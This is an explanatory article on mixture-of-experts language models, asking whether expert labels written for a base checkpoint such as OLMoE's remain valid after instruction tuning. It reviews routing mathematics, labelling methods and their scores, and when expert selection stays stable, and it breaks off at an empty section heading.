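# Do labels given to the experts of a base mixture-of-experts model still hold after instruction tuning?

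## Experts, routers and the step from base to instruct model

A mixture-of-experts language model is a transformer (the neural-network design behind nearly all current chatbots) that has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, in a layer instead of one large one. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a component called the router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores run. The model can therefore store a great deal in its weights while doing only a fraction of the arithmetic per token that running every expert would require.

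Developers usually release mixture-of-experts models in two versions. The base checkpoint is the model after pretraining, when it can do little except continue a passage. Further training on instructions and preferences turns it into the instruct checkpoint, the chat version. Researchers have begun to write expert labels for these models, which are short plain-language descriptions of when an expert runs and what it does. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), for example, describes one expert as closing LaTeX environments and another as handling patent and legal citations. Anyone who wants to use labels from the base checkpoint on the instruct checkpoint needs to know whether the labels still describe its experts.

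### One layer, step by step

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every sublayer reads this vector and adds its output to it. In OLMoE-1B-7B the vector has 2,048 entries. This model is convenient for studying experts because Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues released it with its training data, code and logs (*OLMoE*, 2024).

Each of OLMoE's 16 layers starts with attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens. The mixture-of-experts part comes next. Its input is the residual stream after a normalisation step; call that input h. The router is a matrix P with one row per expert, and multiplying the two gives one score per expert:

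z = Ph

Each score is the dot product of h with one row of P, so it is high when h points the way that row points. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, build their whole argument on this linearity: if two tokens arrive with similar h, their scores must be similar too, and so must the experts that run. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one over all the experts:

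pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Top-k selection keeps the k experts with the highest scores and skips the rest. In OLMoE k is 8, out of 64. Each selected expert i computes its own output Eᵢ(h), the layer multiplies that output by the expert's routing weight pᵢ, and the layer's output is the sum:

y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(h), over the selected experts only

The vector y then goes back into the residual stream.

Suppose a router selects two of four experts (k = 2) and scores them 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. The softmax turns these scores into weights of roughly 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. The first two experts run with those weights, and the third contributes nothing, although its score was only half a point below the second's. The two weights add up to 0.83 because the softmax covered all four experts. OLMoE leaves them unchanged, while other models rescale the selected weights to sum to one or use a sigmoid instead of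 the softmax. This difference matters when comparing routing weights across model families, but much less when comparing a base checkpoint with its own instruct checkpoint, since both normally follow the same rule.

An OLMoE expert consists of three matrices with about 6.3 million parameters in total. Two of them each map h to 1,024 intermediate values. The expert passes one set of values through a smooth nonlinearity and multiplies it, entry by entry, with the other, and the third matrix maps the result back to 2,048 entries. The model has 64 experts in each of 16 layers, and these 1,024 experts hold about 6.4 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters. All the routers together hold about 2.1 million, or 0.03 percent. An expert label covers both what the expert does, which depends on its three large matrices, and when it runs, which depends on its row of P, the 63 other rows it competes with,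 and the h that earlier layers deliver.

Some models add shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router's scores. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, announced by Alibaba's Qwen team in 2024, has four shared experts and 60 routed experts, four of which run on each token. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts and 64 routed experts, according to *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025). Muennighoff and colleagues tried a shared expert, saw no benefit and left it out.

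| Model | Routed experts per layer | Routed experts that run | Shared experts | Parameters in total | Parameters active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | none | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 60 | 4 | 4 | 14.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 | 15.7 billion | 2.4 billion |

A shared expert is active for every token, and instruction tuning cannot change that. The part of its label about when it is active therefore stays correct, and only the description of what it does can become wrong.

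### What happens between the two checkpoints

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next token, but on examples of a request followed by a good answer. OLMoE is trained for two passes over about 608,000 of these examples, a large share of which are code and mathematics.

Preference training follows. OLMoE's developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which works from pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. For each answer, take the log-probability under the model in training and subtract the log-probability under a frozen copy from the start of the stage. Call the difference Δ. The loss on a pair is

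−log σ(β(Δ_preferred − Δ_rejected))

where σ is the logistic function. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and β sets how firmly the objective ties the model to the frozen copy. Muennighoff and colleagues used a β of 0.1 and 60,800 pairs.

Some recipes add reinforcement learning. The second OLMoE release (January 2025) has a third stage in which programs check the model's answers, for example to mathematics problems, and the result is used as the reward. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 64.6 to 72.4 during that stage.

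Instruction tuning is brief compared with pretraining. The first OLMoE took about ten days to pretrain on 256 H100 processors and 47 hours to tune on 32 of them, so tuning used around 2.4 percent as much processor time. The learning rates were also lower, at 2 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, against a listed pretraining peak of 4 × 10⁻⁴. The model's benchmark scores still rose sharply. Its GSM8K score went from 3.0 to 40.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 45.5 after DPO, and its score on a test of following precise instructions went from 16.6 to 48.1. The short training and low learning rates suggest that the experts barely change, but the gains could come from either a deep change in the network or a slight one that lets existing abilities show. Benchmark scores are not enough to determine which happened, so the experts themselves have to be examined.

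The choice of base checkpoint also matters. OLMoE's instruct checkpoint was trained from the last pretraining checkpoint, which follows a final stretch of 100 billion tokens in which the learning rate falls to zero. Labels from an earlier checkpoint therefore have to hold through more training. The January 2025 release has its own base checkpoint, and its final stretch of pretraining includes FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions, at 16.7 percent of the mix. A base model may therefore already have been trained on instructions, and labels from one release don't apply to the other's instruct checkpoint.

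### The chat template

The chat template converts the turns of a conversation into the single sequence of tokens that an instruct checkpoint takes as input. It places special tokens around each message to mark whose turn it is and where the turn ends. In Qwen's published example code, the program passes a system message and a user's request to a function that applies the template and adds the opening of the assistant's turn. The text the model generates next is the reply.

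These markers go through the layers like any other token. Each has its own h and its own scores, and a set of experts runs for each. Later tokens also attend to the markers, so the same question can reach a given router as a slightly different vector when the template surrounds it. Labels tend to come from ordinary text, which contains few or no such markers. Herbst and colleagues, for example, searched the Pile, a general text corpus, for passages that activate each expert. Because the template isn't part of the weights, an experimenter can add it to the base checkpoint's input or omit it from the instruct checkpoint's.

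### Which weights may change

Instruction tuning ordinarily updates all of a model's parameters, including its embeddings, attention, routers and experts. In *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning*, Zhou, Du and colleagues (2023) updated every parameter by default, then tried freezing parts of the network. Freezing the routers raised the average benchmark scores of their two test models from 37.7 to 38.0 and from 37.8 to 38.2, gains they did not consider significant. Freezing the experts lowered the scores to 36.2 and 37.3. These results apply only loosely to other models, because both test models were small encoder-decoders of an older design, and in one of them experts select tokens instead of tokens selecting experts. Still, they suggest that instruction tuning benefits more from changing experts than from changing routers. This is a problem for the "what" half of a label, which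 describes what an expert does and so depends on the expert's weights. The "when" half, which describes when the expert is used, may not hold even if the router is frozen, because the router's input h can still change.

Pretraining also usually includes a load-balancing loss, which penalizes uneven use of the experts. Whether developers keep this loss during tuning matters because it directly affects the routers. The OLMoE paper contradicts itself on this point, since the loss is off during tuning according to the main text but on according to an appendix. The main text is probably right, because the average score it gives for the finished instruct checkpoint, 57.7, matches the run without the loss. The run with the loss scored 57.1.

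People outside the large developers often tune models with low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices attached to chosen parts of an otherwise frozen network. Whether the expert labels still hold then depends on which parts have adapters, so it is worth checking this before testing any labels.

### Why experts can be matched by index

Swapping experts 17 and 42 in one layer, along with rows 17 and 42 of P, leaves the output y unchanged for every input. An expert's number is therefore arbitrary, and which expert develops which function depends on the random starting weights and on chance during training. If a developer retrained OLMoE from different random starting weights, expert 17 in layer 9 of the new model would be no more likely to resemble the old expert 17 than the old expert 42. One could search for the best pairing of experts between the two models, but there may be no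 good one, because the new experts might specialize in entirely different ways.

Instruction tuning starts from a copy of the base weights and changes them by many small gradient steps, which don't renumber the experts. Expert 17 in layer 9 of the instruct checkpoint is therefore expert 17 in layer 9 of the base checkpoint after further training, unless somebody has pruned, merged or reordered experts along the way. Anyone with both checkpoints can match each expert to its base version. Qwen publishes its base and chat checkpoints separately, and the OLMoE release also includes the intermediate checkpoint between supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

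Because the instruct model is trained from the base model, a label given to a base expert can be checked against the instruct expert with the same index. Label survival, the degree to which the old description still fits that expert, can't be inferred from this shared origin and has to be measured.

### Why it matters whether the labels carry over

To label each expert, Herbst and colleagues searched a corpus for the 20 passages with the strongest effect, then used language models to write a one-sentence description and check it against 20 further examples. They did this for 512 experts in eight of OLMoE's 16 layers, and for three layers in each of two larger models. Repeating these automated steps takes compute, but the manual work is harder to scale. For a causal test of just 30 experts, the team checked 20 test prompts per expert by hand. If no labels carried over, each new instruct checkpoint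 would require the same effort again.

The instruct checkpoint is the one people use. Herbst and colleagues hope that expert labels will make auditing and debugging easier, but warn that a short description can hide how much an expert's role depends on the prompt. Much of the behavior an auditor would look for comes partly from tuning. On XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones, OLMoE's score rose from 59.7 to 84.1 with supervised fine-tuning alone. Labels from a checkpoint that had hardly learned to refuse may therefore mislead an auditor who is looking for the experts behind a refusal.

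Researchers have asked the same question about dictionary features, which do not depend on experts. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned set. Each direction is a feature, and many features respond to one recognisable kind of text, so researchers can describe them in words, as they do with experts. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, so that each feature has one direction in each model. When a feature's direction is long in one model and has a length close to zero in the other, that is a sign, though not proof, that only one of the models uses it.

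## What an expert label claims and how well it fits the base model

Herbst and colleagues give expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE the label "Closes LaTeX mathematical environments by predicting closing braces and formatting markers." A reader can take three separate claims from it. The routing claim is that the router selects this expert for tokens in LaTeX formulas and rarely for anything else. The output claim is that the vector the expert adds to the residual stream makes closing braces more likely. The removal claim, which the label only implies, is that the model would be worse at closing LaTeX environments without this expert.

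Each claim calls for a different test. Researchers usually test the routing claim by giving a judge, often another language model, the label and a set of texts, only some of which activate the expert. The judge decides which texts fit the label. Precision is the share of accepted texts that really activate the expert, and recall is the share of activating texts that the judge accepts. The detection score combines the two:

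F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A label that is too broad lowers precision, and a label that is too narrow lowers recall.

Researchers often test the output claim with the logit lens. At the end of the network, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a single expert's output by the same matrix shows which tokens that expert promotes. Testing the removal claim requires an ablation, which means running the model with the expert switched off and measuring how much worse its predictions become. Researchers can switch the expert off by setting its output to zero or by stopping the router from selecting it. Stopping the router may hide some of the damage, because the expert with the next-highest router score then runs instead and may do similar work.

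### Labels from an expert's strongest effects

Herbst and colleagues begin with the texts on which an expert changes the residual stream most. They took one random 32-token passage from each document in the Pile until they had processed two million tokens. For every token that reached an expert, they calculated

strength = pᵢ ‖Eᵢ(h)‖

where pᵢ is the routing weight and ‖Eᵢ(h)‖ is the length of the expert's output vector. The routing weight is not enough on its own, since the router can select an expert that then outputs almost nothing. Each passage gets the strength of its strongest token.

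The team randomly divided each expert's 40 strongest passages into three groups. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google language model, used 20 of them to write the label. Its prompt showed which tokens in each passage had reached the expert, the strength of up to five of them, and the three tokens the expert promoted most at those points. The prompt specified a label of one sentence, 3 to 12 words long. Ten more passages served as positive examples for testing the label, and the last ten as negative examples for testing other experts' labels. In each test, Gemini received the label with ten passages from the expert and ten from other experts in the same layer, and judged whether the highlighted tokens in each passage fitted the label.

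Most experts scored above 0.8, in both early and late layers. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored highest, often above 0.9, while Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B had lower and more variable scores. Herbst and colleagues connect the difference to sparsity, since Qwen3 runs only 8 of 128 experts per token. That explanation remains a guess, because only three models were compared and they differ in many other ways.

A label can reach an F1 of 0.8 even if it fits half the passages that belong to other experts, because a judge that accepted all ten positives and five of the ten negatives would get exactly that score. A judge that accepted all 20 passages would still score 0.67. With so few passages, a single error also changes the score noticeably. If the judge makes no false acceptances, missing two positives instead of one lowers F1 from 0.95 to 0.89.

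The choice of passages matters even more. An average OLMoE expert runs on one token in eight, or about 250,000 of the two million tokens. Herbst and colleagues write and test each label on the 40 passages with the strongest effects, so the score measures how well the label fits the expert's strongest effects, but not how well it fits the rest of what the router sends there.

Even at the peaks, some labels miss. Herbst and colleagues examined five with unusually low scores, and most of these were too narrow:

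- Expert 5 in layer 11 of OLMoE completes all sorts of beginnings, including ordinary words such as "jungle", file paths and web addresses. The abbreviation "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 passages, and Gemini wrote a label about common abbreviations. The judge never accepted a wrong passage but found only 30 percent of the right ones, for an F1 of 0.46.
- Expert 10 in layer 15 predicts verbs of many kinds after modal verbs, adverbs and "to". A few passages with words like "defeat" and "prevail" led Gemini to restrict the label to achieving and overcoming, and it scored 0.18.
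- Expert 76 in layer 24 of Qwen3 runs on explanations and general truths on any subject. Its passages mentioned Murphy's Law and Socrates, so its label limits it to philosophical, legal and logical propositions. It scored 0.30.

In all three cases Gemini mistook something conspicuous in the 20 passages for the rule that connects them.

### Testing what the expert writes

The judge is never shown the tokens that an expert promotes, so a detection score doesn't test the output claim, even when the label is worded as a prediction. Herbst and colleagues designed a trigger-target test for this claim. They picked ten random experts from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE and had Gemini write 20 short texts per expert from the label alone. Each text has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the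 room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target.

The team then used direct logit attribution, which splits the model's score for a target word into contributions from each component. An expert's contribution is roughly the dot product of its output vector with the target word's unembedding vector, after an adjustment for the final normalisation. In most cases the labelled expert made the largest contribution in its layer or was among the top eight. The team also tested each expert on control prompts written for other experts in the same layer. In 80 percent of these cases the router did not select the expert.

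The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts, so the router leaves an average expert unselected on 87.5 percent of tokens, and the control result is roughly what chance would produce. A place in the top eight also means little more than being selected. The 56 unselected experts contribute zero, so any selected expert that raises the target word's score ranks in the top eight. The better evidence is that the router consistently selected the experts on prompts written from their labels, and that many of them ranked first. A label that can be used to write new texts on which the expert runs has passed a real test of its routing claim, and ranking first supports its output claim.

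Direct attribution also ignores an expert's effects through later layers. This omission is large for layer 4, whose output passes through 11 more layers before the model makes its prediction. Attribution doesn't involve ablating experts, so the removal claim remains untested for these 30 experts. Herbst and colleagues advise users to treat labels as tentative and check them with ablations and unfamiliar texts.

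### Where routing and output come apart

Herbst and colleagues also measured how specialized each expert is, without using labels. They grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of tokens with similar unembedding vectors and computed the share of each expert's incoming tokens that falls in each cluster. The routing specialization score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these shares and the layer's average, where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap. The output specialization score is the same measure for the tokens an expert promotes. The scores below use 5,000 clusters.

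| Expert in OLMoE | Subject of the label | Detection F1 | Routing specialization | Output specialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | closing LaTeX environments | 1.0 | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | role-playing-game mechanics | 0.82 | 0.102 | 0.417 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | non-Western names and places | 0.88 | 0.176 | 0.130 |

Expert 59 mostly receives common connecting words such as "and", "of" and "into". Its output promotes game vocabulary such as "raid" and "spell". Its label describes the output and the surrounding text well, but not the tokens the router sends it.

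Expert 60's label has a different problem. It describes names and locations from Asia and Africa, and it scored 0.88. When Herbst and colleagues looked more closely, they concluded that the expert detects letter sequences such as "iy" and "aw" and promotes fragments that look similar. These sequences are common in transliterated names, so the label predicts well on Pile text. It would fail on text where the sequences appear without such names, or the names without the sequences. The expert's examples already include one such mismatch, a passage about the website GuruFocus.com.

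There is less evidence about the effects of removing experts. Wang and colleagues pruned the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer, to the 12 experts that ran most often on a single hand-written paragraph. Pruning two layers raised the model's prediction loss by less than 10 percent on plain prompts, but substantially on texts that also included completions. The measured effect of removing an expert thus depends on the test texts, and an ablation on Pile passages may not show what the expert contributes to an answer.

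### Labels from dictionary features

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) address only the routing claim. They use a sparse autoencoder to break the residual stream into features, find those that bring an expert into the top k, and have a language model describe them together.

To find the features, they calculate how far an expert is from the selection threshold. Let zᵢ be the expert's router score and τᵢ the k-th highest score among all the other experts. The margin is

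mᵢ = zᵢ − τᵢ

and the router selects the expert when the margin is positive. Each active feature f has a strength a and a direction d. The feature's contribution to the margin is approximately

c = a (d · ∇mᵢ)

where ∇mᵢ is the gradient of the margin, the direction in which a small change to the residual stream would raise it fastest. Removing the feature would lower the margin by about c. Lasy and colleagues average the positive contributions over tokens where the router selects the expert, then subtract the average over tokens where it does not. This favors features that tip the decision over those that are simply common. They keep the 45 highest-scoring features for each expert and assign no feature to more than one expert.

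Each feature has two sets of passages in which it is active, one where the router selects the expert and one where it does not. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, reads all 45 groups and writes one description, merging groups that share a pattern and keeping the others separate. The results are very different from a 12-word label. For example, the description of expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b covers words for injuries such as "bruised", code and legal citations, the last parts of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

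To score a description, Lasy and colleagues show a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 15 passages in which the router selects the expert and 85 in which it never does. The descriptions averaged an F1 of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for a list of the 100 tokens that most often reach each expert. On gpt-oss-20b, showing the language model whole passages that activate the expert, without any features, gave an F1 of 0.42. Recall was 0.81 but precision was 0.30, which means the descriptions were too broad. With features, precision rose to 0.47 and recall fell to 0.64.

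The descriptions are the limitation, and the choice of judge does not seem to explain the results. Two people labelled 150 examples from 25 experts and agreed with each other 81 percent of the time, while people agreed with the judge 86 percent of the time. On gpt-oss-20b, even a paragraph built from 45 features misses about a third of the passages that activate the expert, and about half the passages the judge accepts do not activate it. Longer descriptions would not help much, since going from 25 to 45 features added about 90 tokens and only 0.03 to the score.

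### Why the two sets of scores are not comparable

The two teams tested their labels for OLMoE very differently, so the figures of 0.8 and 0.6 don't show that Herbst and colleagues have the better labels. Herbst and colleagues take their positive passages from an expert's 40 strongest, whereas Lasy and colleagues use passages in which the router selects the expert at any strength. The judges also had different instructions. Gemini only had to decide whether the highlighted tokens fit the label. Luna had to rate the match from 0 to 4, and only ratings of 2 or more counted as a match. Luna's instructions also warned against false positives and said that a shared topic was not enough.

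The mix of positives and negatives strongly affects F1, even when the label and the judge's skill stay the same. If a judge accepts 64 percent of the positives and 12.7 percent of the negatives, then with 15 positives and 85 negatives it accepts 9.6 correct passages and 10.8 wrong ones on average, for an F1 of 0.54. With ten of each, it accepts 6.4 correct passages and 1.3 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.72. For the same reason, a judge that accepts everything scores 0.67 on the balanced test and 0.26 on the unbalanced one, as Lasy and colleagues point out.

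Lasy and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running the method of Herbst and colleagues through their own test. That method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, where it did worse than the simple token list. The labels for 19 percent of OLMoE's experts were so narrow that they scored exactly zero. RouterInterp scored highest in every layer of both models.

The test favors descriptions that cover everything that brings an expert into use, which a 12-word sentence about the strongest passages cannot do. Lasy and colleagues also scored new labels they generated for the comparison, not the published ones. Even so, the low scores show that labels written from an expert's strongest passages are poor predictors of its everyday use. Such labels can still help explain what an expert does on those passages, but they are likely to be wrong often about which experts will run on a given text.

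### Specialists, collections or neither

The scores are tied to a disagreement about what experts are. Herbst and colleagues see them as fine-grained task experts, which do narrow jobs such as completing chemical names or closing brackets rather than covering whole fields such as biology. Besides the labels, they cite the output specialization scores in OLMoE's late layers, which are low with 10 broad clusters and much higher with 5,000 narrow ones. Part of this rise would be expected whatever the experts do, because splitting a cluster can reveal differences between an expert and its layer but can never hide any. The low scores for broad clusters are better evidence against experts that cover whole fields.

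Lasy and colleagues propose the superposed specialisation hypothesis, according to which an expert handles a collection of narrow, largely unrelated features. The name comes from superposition, the way neural networks store more features than they have neurons by letting unrelated features share them. Similarly, two features that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other, so injuries and diodes can share one more easily than injuries and diseases. Lasy and colleagues add that the load-balancing loss also favours this arrangement. If a training batch covers only a few topics, the loss still spreads its tokens over all the experts, which splits each topic up. This second argument depends on small batches, but OLMoE's contain four million tokens, enough to cover a great many topics.

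One test of whether each expert has a single coherent field took the expert's 20 most predictive features, described each one, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single field, all 20 should fall into the same cluster. They fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. Features drawn at random would fall into about 16.6 clusters if the clusters were equally large, and fewer if they were not. An expert's features are therefore somewhat more coherent than a random set, but much closer to a random set than to a single field.

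The two accounts conflict less than the papers suggest, partly because each method favours the answer it produced. Herbst and colleagues look only at the strongest passages and ask Gemini what they have in common, which produces one job per expert. Lasy and colleagues start from 45 separate features and don't allow two experts to share one, which could divide a theme that several experts have in common. An expert could easily have one job at which its effect is strongest and many lesser ones that account for most of its tokens. Unrelated inputs might also need the same processing, a possibility that Lasy and colleagues leave open. The expert would then seem specialized when judged by its output but not by its inputs, much like the LaTeX and role-playing experts in OLMoE.

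Wang and colleagues doubt that people can read these patterns at all. They took solutions to 30 problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, written by 60 different reasoning models, and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they recorded the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 percent of all selections. They measured the overlap between two solutions as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap between different models' solutions to the same problem was about 60 percent, which was no higher than the overlap between one model's solutions to different problems and well below the overlap between one model's repeated attempts at the same problem.

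The 60 percent figure describes how one network routes different texts, so it does not estimate how much the experts of a base checkpoint and its instruct checkpoint have in common. It does show that changing the author affects routing about as much as changing the problem. This counts against labels that name a topic, such as "geometry problems". It counts less against labels about word fragments, syntax or formatting, because two authors will differ in all of these even when they solve the same problem.

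Two other findings are harder to reconcile with any label. Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned model, pairs of requests that differed in concept, style or language. The model used nearly the same experts to read both requests in a pair. Once it began to answer, the experts stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and nothing in the prompt indicated which would happen. In its late layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost identical experts for a difficult exam question and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon until it started writing. Wang and colleagues found no comparable overlap in an instruction-tuned version of ERNIE that does not write out its reasoning, and the overlap in gpt-oss-20b weakened when they left out the chat template. They suspect that late layers already represent the answer the model is about to give, which for gpt-oss-20b always begins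 in much the same way. Labels based on passages that a model only reads may therefore be wrong for the same experts when it writes.

Labels can still be useful. Descriptions from RouterInterp predict routing far better than chance, and new prompts based on the labels from Herbst and colleagues activated the right experts. But the evidence favors labels that list several uses over labels that name one, and gives little support to labels that name a field.

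### Which checkpoints the labels describe

Labels only count as base labels if they come from a base checkpoint, and the names of the labelled models do not settle this.

| Model | Labelled by | Layers labelled | How the paper identifies the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Herbst and colleagues | 8 of 16 | short name only |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | Herbst and colleagues | 3 of 28 | short name only |
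| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Herbst and colleagues | 3 of 48 | short name only |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Lasy and colleagues | 4 of 16 | short name only |
| gpt-oss-20b | Lasy and colleagues | 5 of 24 | short name only |

The short name ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B could refer to either a base or an instruction-tuned model. Wang and colleagues use two versions, one with "Base" in its name and one with "PT", which they describe as instruction-tuned. They also treat gpt-oss-20b as a reasoning model and run it with a chat template, so the scores for that model probably describe a post-trained checkpoint. For OLMoE, Qwen3 and ERNIE, whether the labelled checkpoint is a base model should count as unverified until someone checks which weights the published code loads.

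Anyone who hopes to reuse the published OLMoE labels needs to know which checkpoint they came from. If they came from the instruct checkpoint, the question becomes whether they also fit the base model, and a good score on the instruct checkpoint is not evidence that they transfer. Labels from an earlier point in pretraining carry an added risk. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, which uses sparse autoencoders to measure specialization, reports that specialization does not rise steadily during training.

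### Labels that cannot survive

A label can hold after tuning only if it fit the expert before tuning. The label about achieving and overcoming scored 0.18 on the checkpoint it came from. If it also scored 0.18 on the other checkpoint, the scores would match, but the label would be wrong about both.

Vague labels are harder to spot because they can appear to hold even after an expert's role changes. In layer 1 of OLMoE, Herbst and colleagues label expert 7 "Mid-word tokens within proper nouns, specialized terminology, or technical abbreviations" and expert 8 "Mid-word tokens within proper nouns, technical terms, and complex identifiers". Several other experts in the layer have nearly identical labels. If instruction tuning made expert 7 do exactly what expert 8 used to do, both labels would fit as well as before, and comparing scores would not reveal the change.

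Many of these cases can be caught on the base checkpoint by having the judge score an expert's passages against both its own label and the labels of other experts in the same layer. If the expert's own label does not score clearly better, it cannot be used to tell whether that expert has changed. The passages should include ordinary uses of the expert as well as the strongest ones, for the same reasons that the published scores are hard to compare.

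It also helps to record which claim each test supported. RouterInterp descriptions have evidence only for routing, so only their claims about routing can be said to hold after instruction tuning. Most labels from Herbst and colleagues have evidence for routing at an expert's peaks, and the 30 experts in the trigger-target test also have some evidence for output. Neither team ablated the experts it labelled, so there is not yet a tested claim about the effect of removing an expert to recheck after instruction tuning.

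## How instruction tuning can make a label false

Instruction tuning can change when the router selects an expert and what the expert does. It also changes what people use the model for, so a label can stay accurate but describe something that now rarely happens. The router is the easiest part to analyse, because its scores come from a single matrix multiplication.

### Two sources of change in a router score

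Suppose both checkpoints process the same token in the same text. In the base checkpoint the router is P and its input is h. In the instruct checkpoint they are P' and h'. Adding and subtracting P'h splits the change in scores into two terms:

P'h' − Ph = P'(h' − h) + (P' − P)h

The first term is the change that comes from earlier parts of the network, where tuning has altered the embeddings, attention and experts that produce the router's input. The second term is the change in the router itself.

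Suppose an expert's router row is (1, 2) in the base checkpoint and (1, 1.5) in the instruct checkpoint, while the input moves from (1, 1) to (1.2, 1.4). The score rises from 3 to 3.3. If we calculate the effect of the input change with the instruct row and the effect of the router change with the base input, they contribute +0.8 and −0.5, so they partly cancel. Using the base row and the instruct input instead gives +1.0 and −0.7. The two splits differ because the changes interact, so anyone who reports how much of a change came from the router should state which split they used.

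Freezing the router removes the second term but not the first, so a frozen router can still select different experts. In *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) tuned the instruct version of Mixtral-8x7B with IA3, an adapter that rescales activations and, as they used it, doesn't change the router's weights. They ranked the experts by how much their router scores changed, then went back to the original model and deleted the half whose scores had changed least. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 44.8 to 28.0 percent, whereas deleting experts at random lowered it to 16.3 percent. The score changes with a frozen router were therefore large and systematic enough to show which experts mattered.

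The best evidence on whether changes to the router or to its input affect expert selection more comes from model merging, which combines the weights of several specialized models that share a base. In *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared merged versions of OLMoE, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen3 with the specialized models they came from. Between 26 and 54 percent of expert selections changed. For each changed selection, they tried the new input with the old router and the old input with the new router. In 78 to 97 percent of cases only the new input changed the selection, and in at most 1.8 percent only the new router did. In the rest, either change alone was enough or both were needed.

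Instruction tuning may not follow the same pattern. Reinforcement learning can change routers more than experts, as *Audio-DeepThinker* (2026) found in a late layer of an audio model. The attribution also applies only within one layer. A changed input to layer 9 may result from different experts running in layers 1 to 8. When Wang, Gu and colleagues edited only router rows in the last five layers of merged models, the inputs to the later routers also shifted. By the final layer, this shift moved the edited experts' scores 0.38 to 0.86 times as much as the edits did.

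### When the selection stays the same

A change in scores changes which experts the router selects only if it reorders experts across the cut-off. Let γ be the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th highest scores in the base checkpoint. If no score moves by as much as γ/2, the router selects the same experts. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, 2026) states this condition, and *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) gives a one-line proof. A selected expert starts at least γ above every unselected one, so it stays ahead if its score falls by less than γ/2 and the other's rises by less than γ/2.

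In the earlier example with four experts and k = 2, the scores were 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. The gap between the second and third scores is 0.5, so if every score changes by less than 0.25, the same two experts are selected. If the second expert's score falls by 0.3 and the third's rises by 0.3, they become 0.7 and 0.8, and the third expert replaces the second. Keeping changes below 0.25 is sufficient but not necessary, because the top score could rise by 10 without affecting the selection.

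Adding the same number to every expert's score changes neither the order of the scores nor the softmax weights. The condition can therefore be relaxed, because the selection stays the same whenever the largest score change minus the smallest is less than γ. If the router uses a sigmoid instead, a common shift still preserves the selection but can change the routing weights.

Load balancing can train the router to treat some changes in h as common shifts. Wang and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the load-balancing loss pushes the router to give every expert the same score along any direction that all hidden states share. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b but not in two models trained without the loss. If instruction tuning or the chat template pushes all hidden states in a new direction, the router has not been trained to ignore it. This is an inference, and it matters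 most for models like OLMoE, whose tuning probably did not use the loss.

The condition guarantees only that the same experts are selected. Their routing weights can still change, and in systems that cap how many tokens an expert may process, a selected expert might not run. The condition also has to hold for each token, because an expert that runs on 12 percent of tokens in both checkpoints may be running on different tokens in each.

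For a single label, the relevant gap is the margin from the previous section, which is the expert's own score minus the score it has to beat. An expert near the top of the ranking has a wide margin, but one that was barely selected can drop out after a tiny change. When Wang and colleagues removed minor directions from the hidden states of several models, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40 percent of tokens. Some of these experts may only have moved up or down a place. Labels based on the passages where an expert has the strongest effect may therefore survive better than labels based on its ordinary use, since a high routing weight contributes to a strong effect. If so, retesting only on those passages would make routing look more stable than it is.

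### What similar hidden states guarantee

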